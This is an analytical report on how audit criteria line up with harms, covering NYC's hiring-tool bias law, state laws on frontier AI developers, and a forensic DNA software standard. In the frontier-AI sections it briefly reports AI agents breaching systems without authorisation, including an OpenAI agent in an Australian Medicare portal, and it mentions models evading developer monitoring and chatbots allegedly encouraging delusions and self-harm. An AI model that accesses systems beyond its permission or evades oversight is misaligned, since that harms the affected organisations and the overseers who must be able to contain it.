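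However, employers set different cut-offs, so readers may learn little about any one employer from a pooled ratio. Gerchick and colleagues found that reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington probably shared some underlying analyses. The researchers often could not tell how much of the data in a report came from the employer that posted it.

### The age claims against Workday

Age is a central issue in *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal lawsuit in California against a company that sells human resources software. The plaintiffs say that Workday's AI hiring features discriminated against them. Workday says that more than 11,500 organisations use its software, though not all of them have switched on those features. In May 2025 the court gave preliminary approval for a collective action over age, and more than 15,000 other applicants have joined. In June 2026 it also let claims under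 California law proceed (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). The judge considered Workday's headquarters in the state a sufficient basis for those claims (Law360, *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*).

On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the court to end the collective action, which would turn it into individual suits (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). The company also opposed wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that employers make the hiring decisions and that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the 15,000. It adds that the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed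 feature and from nearly 500 that had not. The hearing is set for March 9, 2027.

The court has not found that the software discriminated against anyone, so the case is evidence of legal exposure, not of proven harm. It also doesn't concern a New York audit. In the coverage table, the age row deserves substantial weight for the vendor and its customers, because they face years of litigation whatever the outcome. For applicants, the weight depends on how often such tools reject people because of their age, which the lawsuit has not established. A 2023 settlement with the EEOC, which Wright and colleagues mention, is firmer evidence that this can happen. It concerned a system that automatically screened out all older applicants, although that system was much cruder than one that scores CVs.

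According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data from discovery (the exchange of evidence before trial) contains no ages. Without ages, neither side can show whether the real ratio is close to 1 or as low as the 0.29 in the example above. If audit rules required an age ratio, employers would have to collect ages, and the parties to a later dispute could start with a measured ratio.

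### Employers that publish no audit

Gaps in the criteria are only one way for an audit law to miss a harm. Suppose hiring software unfairly rejects three people:

- A 55-year-old applied to an employer that met every requirement of the law. Only new criteria would have exposed the problem.
- A Black woman applied to an employer that considered its tool outside the law. The criteria cover her case, but nobody applied them.
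- An Asian man applied to an employer whose auditor guessed applicants' race from their names. The rules forbid this, but the city did not notice.

Wright and colleagues tried to find out how many employers publish audits. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for audit reports and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. After checks and a follow-up survey, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of these, 14 reports and 12 notices came from the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time.

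The researchers could not say how many of the other employers had broken the law. An employer may publish nothing because it uses no such tool, has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or is keeping its audit private. The researchers call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. The sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent other kinds of work. But a broader search by Gerchick and colleagues a year later didn't find many more audits. They located audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, and found a 2024 follow-up for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

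People who work on these audits largely blame the definition of a covered tool. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 17 experts and practitioners between July 2023 and January 2024. One said the definition "creates huge loopholes", and those who knew how the law was drafted said that AI vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken it. (Vague wording can also weaken an audit that does take place.)

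Employers also have a financial reason not to publish their audits. The fine is at most $1,500 a day per violation, which Wright and colleagues convert to $547,500 a year, while a published ratio below 0.8 could lead to a federal investigation or a private lawsuit that costs far more. Several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Some also believed that many hiring tools, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8. That is the impression of a small group of interviewees, but it suggests that published audits show better results than unpublished ones.

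### Violations the city missed

Even a published audit may break the rules. The auditors whom Groves and colleagues interviewed said some of their peers still inferred race or sex from names. One client had no data on gender and assumed an even split because the national population is about half female. One auditor said it would be easy to pick rows of a client's data that gave "stellar results", since the official guidance barely covers sampling. Auditors also struggled to get data. The law puts duties on employers, but vendors often hold the records, and some refused to release them or cited confidentiality agreements.

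In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The city's department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems, DLA Piper reports. These concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Both work for DCI, a consulting firm that carries out such audits.

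The comparison is good evidence that the city's checks were weak, because both reviews covered the same 32 companies. It doesn't show that 17 of them broke the law, because the 17 are potential violations and one company could account for several. All 32 had published an audit, so the comparison is no evidence about employers that published none.

The city relied mainly on complaints, but three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department. A low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers comply, especially since some applicants never learn that software rejected them. The department told the Comptroller that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited, and that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance.

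Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave the department no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely used it. The department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to look into why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them.

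WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's November alert, predicts more aggressive enforcement under the department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, who has more money and staff. Stronger enforcement could help the second and third applicants in the example above, but it would not help the 55-year-old, whose employer already complies.

### The case for a narrow metric

Local Law 144's narrow scope has advantages. Lam and colleagues argue that a precise, narrow scope makes it possible to measure audits and compare them. Gerchick's team could combine 116 audits by 11 auditors into one dataset because nearly all of them reported the same statistic. An impact ratio is easier to check than an opinion that a tool is "fair", because anyone with the applicant counts can recalculate it in seconds. Several of the auditors in *Auditing Work* also wanted a mandatory standard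 metric, as long as it suited its purpose. One saw the law as a first attempt that was bound to be flawed but had to come before better ones.

Still, auditors applied the law's simple formula inconsistently. Under the law, the ratio can never exceed 1, because it divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. Yet Gerchick and colleagues found a ratio above 1 in 54% of the audits, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. Small groups may explain some of the disagreement. If a tool selects three of a group's five applicants, using that 60% rate as the denominator would make every other group look badly treated. The rules could settle such details fairly easily, but settling the details of a broad criterion like fairness would be much harder.

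Simplicity is therefore a good reason to keep the formula, but not to leave out age, since an age ratio uses the same division and needs only one more piece of information about each applicant. Simplicity is a better reason to leave out disability, where a single ratio could mislead, and job performance, which an employer can observe only months later and only among the people it hired.

An audit with narrow criteria can support only an equally narrow conclusion, such as "The tool selected men and women at similar rates in 2025". One vendor instead wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". According to Gerchick and colleagues, the public version of that audit did not even report how many applicants were in each group.

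## Compare the criteria with the harms in audits of leading AI developers

Comparing criteria with harms is harder for companies that build the most capable AI models than it is under New York's hiring law. The hiring law requires a calculation, while the rules for these developers mostly require documents and procedures. An audit of a developer also covers a whole company, whose models people use to write software, ask about symptoms and find companionship.

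### Six texts to audit against

An auditor of such a company could take criteria from any of these texts:

| Text | Status | Start |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own safety policy | Voluntary, unless a law obliges the company to follow it | Varies |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act | August 2025, when the Act's duties for these models began |
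| California's SB 53 | Law | January 1, 2026 |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary | September 29, 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Law | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Law | January 1, 2027; yearly audits from January 1, 2028 |

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, after vetoing a stricter bill from the previous year's session (Goodwin, 2025). SB 53's main duties fall on "large frontier developers", which are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The law doesn't require an audit, but each of these companies must write, publish and follow a *frontier AI framework* that describes its approach to ten subjects. These include the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the safeguards that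 then apply, the security of unreleased models, the company's internal use of its models and its use of outside assessors.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature then replaced it with a text that copies most of California's wording (New York State Senate, 2026). The new text doesn't require an audit either, but developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days.

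Illinois went further on July 6, 2026, becoming the first state to require annual independent audits of these developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law firm Latham & Watkins reports that the audit duty applies above the same $500 million revenue threshold, and that fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The auditor assesses compliance with the law itself, SB 315, and the company publishes a redacted report, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended.

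The White House accord carries the signatures of President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. ("Super intelligence" is the US administration's new term for AI.) It has four layers, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended.
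2. An internal team checks that those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

### Auditing a company against its own promises

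SB 53 lists the subjects a framework must address, but the company decides what to promise about each one. Suppose one developer promises to test its models for dangerous abilities every week and misses two weeks in a year. Another promises to test "when appropriate" and tests twice that year. An auditor who checks whether each company followed its framework would report a failure at the first developer and none at the second, although the first tested 25 times as often.

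The companies can also change their promises. In California and New York, a developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company that expects to miss one of its own targets could lower the target before the audit. Having to publish the change would deter this somewhat, but the company would still pass the audit.

These laws improve on purely voluntary policies. A developer now breaks the law if it ignores its framework or makes a materially false statement about following it. The developer also knows its own models best, and a legislature that wrote detailed technical limits into a statute would probably have to rewrite them within a year. But an audit against self-written promises can catch only a company that breaks them, not one that promised too little.

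The international standard for assurance work presumes that criteria set by law are suitable. That presumption deserves less weight than usual under SB 315 because the company writes much of the criteria's content. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to judge companies against regulations and industry best practice as well as company policy, and to set their own measures instead of just confirming the company's. They say this requires "a meaningful set of safety and security standards", which the industry is still developing.

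### What counts as a catastrophe

The frameworks in California and New York have to deal only with *catastrophic risk*, which both states define in the same way. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes in a single incident: death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, the model must also do at least one of the following:

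- give expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The words "single incident" exclude harms that build up over many small events. If a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides in 60 separate conversations, no single incident would have involved more than one death. Similarly, a model that helps swindlers take $2,000 from each of 600,000 people has contributed to losses of $1.2 billion, but the risk counts as catastrophic only if the whole scheme is one incident.

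The human oversight condition excludes some harms that are large enough to count. On a plain reading, a hacker who directs a model step by step through an attack on a hospital network is supervising it, so the clause on cyberattacks would not cover the attack, no matter how many patients died.

From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change three definitions that concern who the state's law covers: "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". This duty doesn't extend to the definition of "catastrophic risk". New York gave its new office a broader task. Its annual reports, due from 2028, must include any updates it recommends to the RAISE Act.

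### Four categories of risk

Brundage and colleagues offer a wider list to compare these texts with. Their 48 authors include staff of several organisations that assess AI companies, so some of them could benefit from more auditing. They divide the risks into four categories:

- *Intentional misuse* means that people use AI to do harm, for instance through cyberattacks, weapons, fraud, large-scale disinformation or sexual images of children.
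- *Unintended system behaviour* means that a system does something its developers and users did not intend, such as permanently deleting critical files.
- *Information security* covers the theft or sabotage of models and the theft of research, customer data or other private information.
- *Emergent social phenomena* arise from the way people and AI interact. Examples are addiction, emotional dependence, psychosis that AI induces or makes worse, and help with self-harm.

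The first three columns below give the paper's ratings. The last two extend the comparison to texts from later in 2026.

| Category | Company policies | SB 53 and RAISE | EU code | SB 315 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional misuse | Partial | Partial | Full | Partial | Partial |
| Unintended system behaviour | Partial | Partial | Full | Partial | Partial |
| Information security | Full | Full | Full | As SB 53 | Not mentioned |
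| Emergent social phenomena | Partial | None | Partial | None | Not mentioned |

SB 315 gets the same ratings as the other two state laws because, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), it closely tracks their definitions and thresholds. The accord's ratings rest on Mascellino's account that its controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that get into computer systems in unintended ways. The list is open-ended, so an auditor could add other risks, but a company could object. The rewriting of the RAISE Act doesn't change its rating. California's SB 813 and AB 1405 don't change the ratings either. They concern the auditors, not the harms, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

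The rating of "full" for information security looks too generous to the state laws, and "partial" would be more accurate. The relevant item in SB 53 concerns only the weights of unreleased models, which are the numbers a model learns in training and what a thief would copy to steal it. The paper's category also includes customer data and users' privacy.

The column on company policies is also hard to use, because it combines the policies of companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. A "partial" rating could mean that every company covers half of a category or that a few cover it well and the others ignore it. Anyone who relies on an audit of one developer should rate that developer's policy separately.

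The largest gap is in the bottom row. An auditor could apply any of the three state laws perfectly and learn nothing about whether a chatbot makes people dependent on it or helps them hurt themselves.

### The check against 300 incidents

Brundage and colleagues tested their list against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database. The four categories covered every incident except those that didn't involve frontier AI and those that didn't cause "very significant harms". The first group included incidents with Waymo's driverless cars, which are very capable on the road but not general-purpose. The second included a machine learning book with invented citations.

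This is a useful check, and few audit standards have had one. But the result doesn't include the number of incidents each exception removed. The categories would cover 97% of the log if the exceptions removed 10 incidents, but only half if they removed 150.

Leaving out driverless cars is reasonable for an audit of frontier developers, as long as another audit covers them. Leaving out minor harms is riskier, because a fault that does little damage once, such as an invented citation, could do a lot across millions of answers. Each case would still look trivial in a log of separate incidents. The exception also depends on what counts as "very significant", and the people affected might judge that differently from the researchers.

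The categories are also so broad that almost any serious incident would fit one of them. One category, emergent social phenomena, is defined partly as whatever does not fit neatly into misuse or unintended behaviour. The log also has the usual gaps in its coverage of rare and unreported harms.

Brundage and colleagues set aside a third group of harms, *structural risks*, before they looked at any incidents. These risks come from the way AI changes the systems around it. People may lose skills that they leave to AI, the economy may change, and society may become more vulnerable to power cuts. No single company causes such harms, so it is hard to say what an auditor of one company should test. Brundage and colleagues limit their list to risks that they can link directly to what a company does or fails to do, but say they don't oppose audits of structural risks. That is a fair limit for an audit,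 but it means a company can pass even if AI puts people out of work.

Checking the same 300 incidents against the state laws' definition of catastrophic risk would be more informative. Probably very few would meet the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion. The result would show how much of the recorded harm is left for others to address. It wouldn't prove the threshold wrong, because the threshold is meant to prevent events that are still rare or unknown.

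### The lawsuits over ChatGPT

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, on October 14, 2026, after Florida filed a similar suit in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the states allege that the company presented the chatbot as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The complaints say that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry. Although these are only allegations, they are specific enough to use as a test of the audit criteria.

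SB 53's criteria would not have required an auditor to look at any of this. Harm in separate conversations doesn't reach the threshold for a single incident, and dangerous medical advice isn't among the listed acts. The ban on misleading statements covers only statements about catastrophic risk and the company's framework, so it wouldn't apply to a false claim that a chatbot is safe for children. The RAISE Act has the same wording, and an audit under SB 315 would have the same gap.

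The EU code does better, with a rating of "partial" for this category. Under the White House accord, an auditor could treat a chatbot's encouragement of delusions as a failure of alignment, meaning that the model doesn't behave as its makers intend. But the accord, as Mascellino describes it, wouldn't require the auditor to do so.

OpenAI's own promises may be the most useful criteria here. If the company says it has protections for teenagers, an auditor can ask what they are and try to get past them. An audit against everything a company has promised could cover more of these harms than an audit against the state laws. The company would have to agree to it, because an SB 315 auditor has to check only the promises the law requires, which concern catastrophes.

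### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks on computers by itself) breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not learn of it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". There have been other incidents. Mascellino reports that OpenAI and Meta have disclosed tests in which models reached beyond their test environments, and that Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission.

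SB 53 was already in force in June. The breach looks like a cyberattack without human oversight, which is the kind of act the law lists, but the damage was far below the threshold. California probably did not require a report. A *critical safety incident* has to involve death or bodily injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Only the last could apply, depending on how the agent got out. New York's law uses the same definition, so its 72-hour deadline would not have helped. In both states, the normal report goes to a state office, not to the organisation whose system the model entered.

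An auditor might still have found the underlying weakness. Frameworks in California and New York must address catastrophic risk from a company's internal use of its models, including models that circumvent oversight. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* also lists risks from internal use as a subject for an Illinois framework, so an SB 315 auditor would have to ask how OpenAI keeps its agents contained. A good auditor would treat the breach as a warning that something worse could happen, but a less curious one could note that the damage was minor and investigate no further. An auditor who examined only the public version of ChatGPT would not have examined OpenAI's internal use of its models at all.

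The White House accord covers the breach much better. Under it, companies should ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways, and Mascellino's account mentions no minimum amount of damage. The accord fits better partly because its signatories agreed to it after the incidents had come to light, so the criterion describes a known problem.

The table uses the marks from the hiring case and assumes that an auditor applied each text in full, whether or not it was in force at the time.

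| Text | Harms alleged in the ChatGPT suits | Medicare breach |
|---|---|---|
| Company policy | Depends on its promises | Depends on its promises |
| SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 | Untested | Partly tested |
| EU code | Partly tested | Probably tested |
| White House accord | Untested | Tested |

The accord covers the breach more clearly than the other texts do, but it also has the least force. In *Schellman CEO*, Avani Desai (2026) points out that the accord doesn't define who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a company that sells AI assurance and so has a commercial interest in stricter rules, but Mascellino's summary of the accord contains no such definitions either.

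### Severe harms first

The state laws are deliberately narrow. An analysis for the California State Assembly calls SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch". Newsom had vetoed that predecessor, and Hochul agreed to the RAISE Act only with changes, so a broader bill might not have become law.

There is also a good argument on the merits for a narrow audit scope. No court can compensate a city for an engineered epidemic. Ordinary harms produce complaints, news stories and lawsuits, which give companies a reason to fix them, but a rare catastrophe gives no such warning, so someone has to look for the risk beforehand. Other laws already cover unsafe products and misleading advertising, and the attorneys general did not need an audit law to sue over ChatGPT. Skilled auditors are also scarce, and time spent on emotional dependence leaves them less for biological weapons.

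The Center for Democracy and Technology has the opposite worry, that outside assessment will neglect the harms that affect people most. Its *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that there is little agreement about the key risks and how they might arise. If so, it is risky for several states to settle on one short list so early. Lawsuits also begin after the harm, such as a teenager's death, and families would rather the system had been tested beforehand.

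However, such a test might be hard to build. An auditor can easily run thousands of simulated conversations with a chatbot, but dependence may develop over months with one real person. The Center says it remains "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to.

How much the narrow scope costs depends largely on how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose that chatbots contribute to 150 scattered deaths a year, and that a catastrophe would kill 10,000 people. All of these figures are invented. If the criteria test for the catastrophe but not for the scattered deaths, coverage is:

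| Chance of a catastrophe each year | Expected deaths from it each year | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 6% |
| 1% | 100 | 40% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 87% |

Someone who believes the bottom row will think the state laws are well aimed, while someone who believes the top row will think they miss almost everything. Nobody can measure the chance directly, so the two could agree on every finding in an audit report and still disagree about how useful it is. The table adds up deaths across the whole population, but for the parents of a teenager who talks to a chatbot every night, most of the risk they can do anything about may come from harms that no state audit has to test for.

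## Check whether the wording lets a weak audit comply

A coverage table shows which harms an auditor is meant to test for, but a standard can name the right harm and still require almost nothing. If the housing association's insurer added the criterion "the auditor shall consider the risk from mould", an auditor could meet it with one sentence in the report.

*Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding wording that lets a weak audit comply, and applies it to ASB 018, the US standard for validating software that compares DNA samples in criminal cases.

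### The software and its likelihood ratio

Several people may have handled a gun or slept under a blanket, so a swab from it often contains a mixture of DNA. At each place on the chromosomes that a laboratory examines, a person usually has two variants, called alleles. Bove (2026), in *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson*, an opinion from a federal appeals court, gives a simple example of the difficulty: three alleles at one place could come from two people or from three. *Probabilistic genotyping software* models the possible combinations and calculates a likelihood ratio (LR):

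LR = probability of the DNA data if the suspect contributed / probability of the same data if an unknown person contributed instead

A ratio above 1 supports the claim that the suspect contributed DNA, and a ratio below 1 counts against it. In Anderson's case, the ratio for DNA on a gun was 11.5 trillion. A false positive is a ratio above 1 for someone who did not contribute, and it can help convict an innocent person. A false negative is a ratio below 1 for someone who did contribute. It can help a guilty person, or hide evidence that someone other than the defendant held the gun.

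The analyst has to tell the software how many people contributed to the mixture. In a real case nobody knows the number, so the analyst estimates it, and a wrong estimate can change the ratio considerably.

Before a laboratory uses the software on real cases, it must do an *internal validation*, testing the software on samples whose contributors it knows. Jin and colleagues treat this as an audit, although a laboratory checking a tool it wants to use is less independent than an outside auditor. The requirements are in ASB 018, the *Standard for Validation of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems* (2020), from the American Academy of Forensic Sciences (AAFS) Standards Board.

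Compliance can help prosecutors get the results before a jury. The trial judge in Anderson's case counted it in favour of TrueAllele, the software used there, and in March 2026 the appeals court upheld the decision to admit the evidence. Bove treats standards as only one sign of reliability, alongside others such as error rates and peer review, and says that judging reliability is "not a check-the-box exercise". A judge who gives compliance any weight still needs to know what it requires.

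### Reading a standard line by line

The method has four steps:

1. Extract every mandatory requirement. In ASB 018, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. It is worth checking this first, because some documents use the words differently. SWGDAM's *Guidelines for the Use of Probabilistic Genotyping with Autosomal STR Typing Results*, from a working group on DNA analysis, state that "shall" and "must" do not turn them into standards.
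2. Write down the most permissive reading of each requirement, as a question that a report can answer with yes or no.
3. State the standard's own goals for each stage of the audit: choosing its scope, setting expectations, testing, judging the results and reporting them.
4. Compare real reports with both lists. Where a report satisfies the permissive reading but misses the goal, go back to the wording that allowed it.

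These are some of the permissive readings that Jin and colleagues used:

| Requirement in ASB 018 | What is enough to comply |
|---|---|
| Evaluate the user's inputs that vary from run to run | Any experiment that changes one input |
| Perform "sufficient studies" to address variability | A test of two samples that captures one source of variability |
| Evaluate which sample types, and how many samples of each, suit the intended use | A claim somewhere in the report that the samples were appropriate |
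| Consider the effect of a wrong number of contributors | Any discussion of its effect on some aspect of the system's behaviour |
| Stay within the conditions that the developer's own validation covered | Nothing, because the researchers consider this always met |

Their list contains 16 requirements, and five of them are impossible to fail once a laboratory has written a validation report. The researchers go too far in the last row of the table, where they argue that the standard defines the developer's validation so broadly that a laboratory's own study could count as part of it. The standard also says that the developer's validation comes before any internal one, so an assessor would probably reject that reading. The other four readings are harder to rule out from the text.

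The goals in step 3 need just as much care, because ASB 018 has no section that sets them out. The researchers inferred them from the standard's definitions and foreword and from AAFS's *Factsheet for ANSI/ASB Standard 018*. The factsheet says validation should establish "the range of DNA profiles upon which the program may be used effectively". The goal is clear, but the factsheet also says it does not interpret the standard, so nobody can fail a laboratory for ignoring that goal.

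### What five compliant reports left out

Jin and colleagues found five validation reports in a public repository, totaling more than 280 pages. They came from New York City (2016 and 2021), Colorado (2018), Palm Beach County in Florida (2019) and Maryland (2024). All five covered versions of the same product, STRmix, which 91 US laboratories use, according to its developers. The reports complied with ASB 018 under the permissive reading, but they fell short of its goals.

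When Palm Beach County and Maryland measured how often the software was wrong, they gave it the true number of contributors to each sample. New York and Colorado used analysts' estimates. In New York's 2021 report, analysts underestimated the number in 25 of 40 five-person samples, and several false negatives occurred in mixtures where they had underestimated it. The error rates from Palm Beach County and Maryland may therefore be too low for real cases.

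The same New York report said that a "trained analyst" would notice certain false negatives and correct them by running the software again. That may be true, but the laboratory did not test whether its analysts could do it. In Colorado, the analysts may not have taken part at all. The Colorado report carries ESR's copyright, and a memo at the front says that ESR submitted the summary and data files, which suggests that the developers did some or all of the work.

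None of the laboratories clearly said in advance what would count as a failure. They wrote that ratios for true contributors should be "high" and that repeated runs should be "close". In Maryland's tests, the false positive rate reached 1.3% and the false negative rate 16%, and the laboratory concluded that the software had performed "as expected". Because Maryland had set no limit, it could have drawn the same conclusion from a false negative rate of 5% or 40%, though 16% could be reasonable for difficult mixtures with little DNA.

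The tests also varied in size, and no report explained why its samples were sufficient. To measure false positives and negatives, New York's 2021 validation used 169 two-person and 40 five-person mixtures, while Maryland's used 30 and 17. To measure precision, or how much the ratio varies between runs on the same data, New York used eight samples with two to five contributors, while Maryland used one four-person sample.

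All five validations tested accuracy only on one-person samples. In ASB 018, "accuracy" means only that the software's ratio matches one calculated by hand or with another program. That comparison is impossible for complicated mixtures, but the standard lists simple two-person mixtures among the suitable cases. The laboratories did test mixtures for false positives and negatives.

Finally, no report used the errors it found to limit which types of sample analysts may test with the software. New York's 2021 report set a range of ratios, from 0.001 to 1,000, that the laboratory would call inconclusive. This filters out weak results, but a false positive with a ratio of one million would still reach the jury. Such extreme errors are most likely when a suspect shares many alleles with a true contributor, as relatives do. Only Colorado and Maryland built mixtures to test relatives.

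Limits by sample type can determine whether a court admits the results. Jin and colleagues report that federal judges excluded the software's results in *Ortiz* and *Johnston* because the samples fell outside the laboratory's validated range. In *Johnston*, six biological relatives had used the comforter from which the DNA came, according to *United States v. Tyler Scott Johnston*, a page from the defence lawyers' association NACDL. Criminal Legal News reports that the analyst's figure of five contributors in *Ortiz* was a "judgment call" and that nobody had validated STRmix for six or more. A judge can make such a ruling only if the validation shows where the range ends.

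### Limits of the study

Three of the five reports are older than ASB 018, and New York's 2021 report does not mention it. Only Maryland claimed to comply. The study suggests that four reports written without apparent regard to the standard could satisfy it anyway, so the standard may have required little that was new. It is not evidence that laboratories read the standard and looked for loopholes.

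Even that depends on the permissive reading. If two samples are "sufficient", almost any study will pass. The researchers chose this reading to find the weakest audit the text allows, and they say laboratory accreditors might read the text more strictly. The reports are also a small and possibly unusual sample. Around 100 should exist in the US, the laboratories that published theirs did so voluntarily, and the developers of STRmix supply a reporting template.

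The researchers read only the validation reports, so they may also have missed restrictions on sample types that laboratories recorded elsewhere. Clause 4.3 of ASB 018, which is not on the researchers' list, requires laboratories to derive their interpretation protocols from internal validation. A laboratory could use such a protocol to tell its analysts never to run five-person mixtures.

Two of the five researchers often testify as expert witnesses about this kind of evidence, and one of them, Dan Krane, was the defence's expert in *Ortiz*. This work gives them a professional interest in the weaknesses of validation studies, and it is also how they came to read dozens of these studies. Readers can check most of the paper's claims about wording because it prints each requirement next to its permissive reading.

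Laboratories' statements give mixed support to the idea that ASB 018 is easy to satisfy. In an *OSAC Registry Compliance Form*, a Texas laboratory wrote that its existing validation already met every requirement, so it needed no additional validation. Cybergenetics (2023), which makes TrueAllele, declared compliance for all the laboratories that use its software. However, the Texas Forensic Science Commission's *OSAC Registry Standard Details* record that a state laboratory in Austin did not implement two provisions until May 2025. Both provisions concern documentation, and a requirement is harder to read permissively when it names a document that either exists or doesn't.

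### The drafting faults

Each gap in the reports can be traced to a fault in the text:

| What the reports lacked | Wording that allowed it | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| A definition of failure | "Predetermined specifications" appears only in the definition of validation | No requirement to write any |
| Limits on sample types | Validation determines the system's "limitations" | Undefined term |
| Error rates based on analysts' estimates | Separate clauses cover error rates and user inputs | Linked requirements split apart |
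| Precision tests on varied samples | Studies shall "address" precision | Weak verb |
| A stated range of casework | Samples must represent the range "intended for analysis" | Missing first step |
| A clear role for the laboratory | "Internal validation studies shall…" | No named actor |
| Enough detail for outsiders to check | Results "should" allow others to reproduce the study | Recommendation instead of requirement |

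The split between error rates and user inputs is easy to miss because each clause looks sensible by itself. A laboratory can satisfy one clause by measuring error rates with the true number of contributors, and the other by entering a wrong number in a separate experiment and noting whether the ratio rises or falls. Palm Beach County and Maryland did this. A defendant would want to know how often the software is wrong when an analyst has to estimate the number of contributors, but neither clause requires a laboratory to measure that.

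The public consultation records show how some of the weak wording survived. In the second round, one commenter wanted to require laboratories to test a range of contributor numbers and proposed changing "should" to "shall". The AAFS Standards Board's *Approval of ASB 018* records that the drafters agreed. But they kept "consider" as the verb that follows, so laboratories must consider the problem but can comply without testing the range.

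Another requirement is missing from the final standard altogether. An early draft published by NIST, the US standards agency, said that the people who design a validation "shall possess" basic knowledge of likelihood ratios. The drafters first weakened this to "should" and rejected a request to change it back.

One commenter predicted the study's main result, writing that the standard was so unspecific that laboratories could fulfil it with "wholly inadequate" studies. The AAFS Standards Board replied that the comment was "non-actionable" because it gave no specifics. That reply was fair under the consultation's rules, which required each comment to propose a solution. The line-by-line method provides the missing specifics by identifying a particular clause, the weakest audit that satisfies it, and a real report that shows the problem.

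### The case for flexible wording

The drafters had reasons to avoid detail. Commenters asked for explicit tests with one or two extra contributors and for tests with relatives, but the board replied that further requirements would be too prescriptive. It also said no single minimum number of samples could suit every laboratory, because DNA tests, settings and types of sample differ. If a laboratory tested a few four-person mixtures, decided the results were poor and refused to interpret such mixtures, forcing it to test hundreds more would waste money.

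This is a good argument against a fixed number, but the commenter had also suggested that the standard could instead say how a laboratory must determine whether it has tested enough. The board's reply did not address this suggestion. Jin and colleagues make a similar distinction. A standard can leave the acceptable error rate to each laboratory and still require the laboratory to choose one, write it down and apply it.

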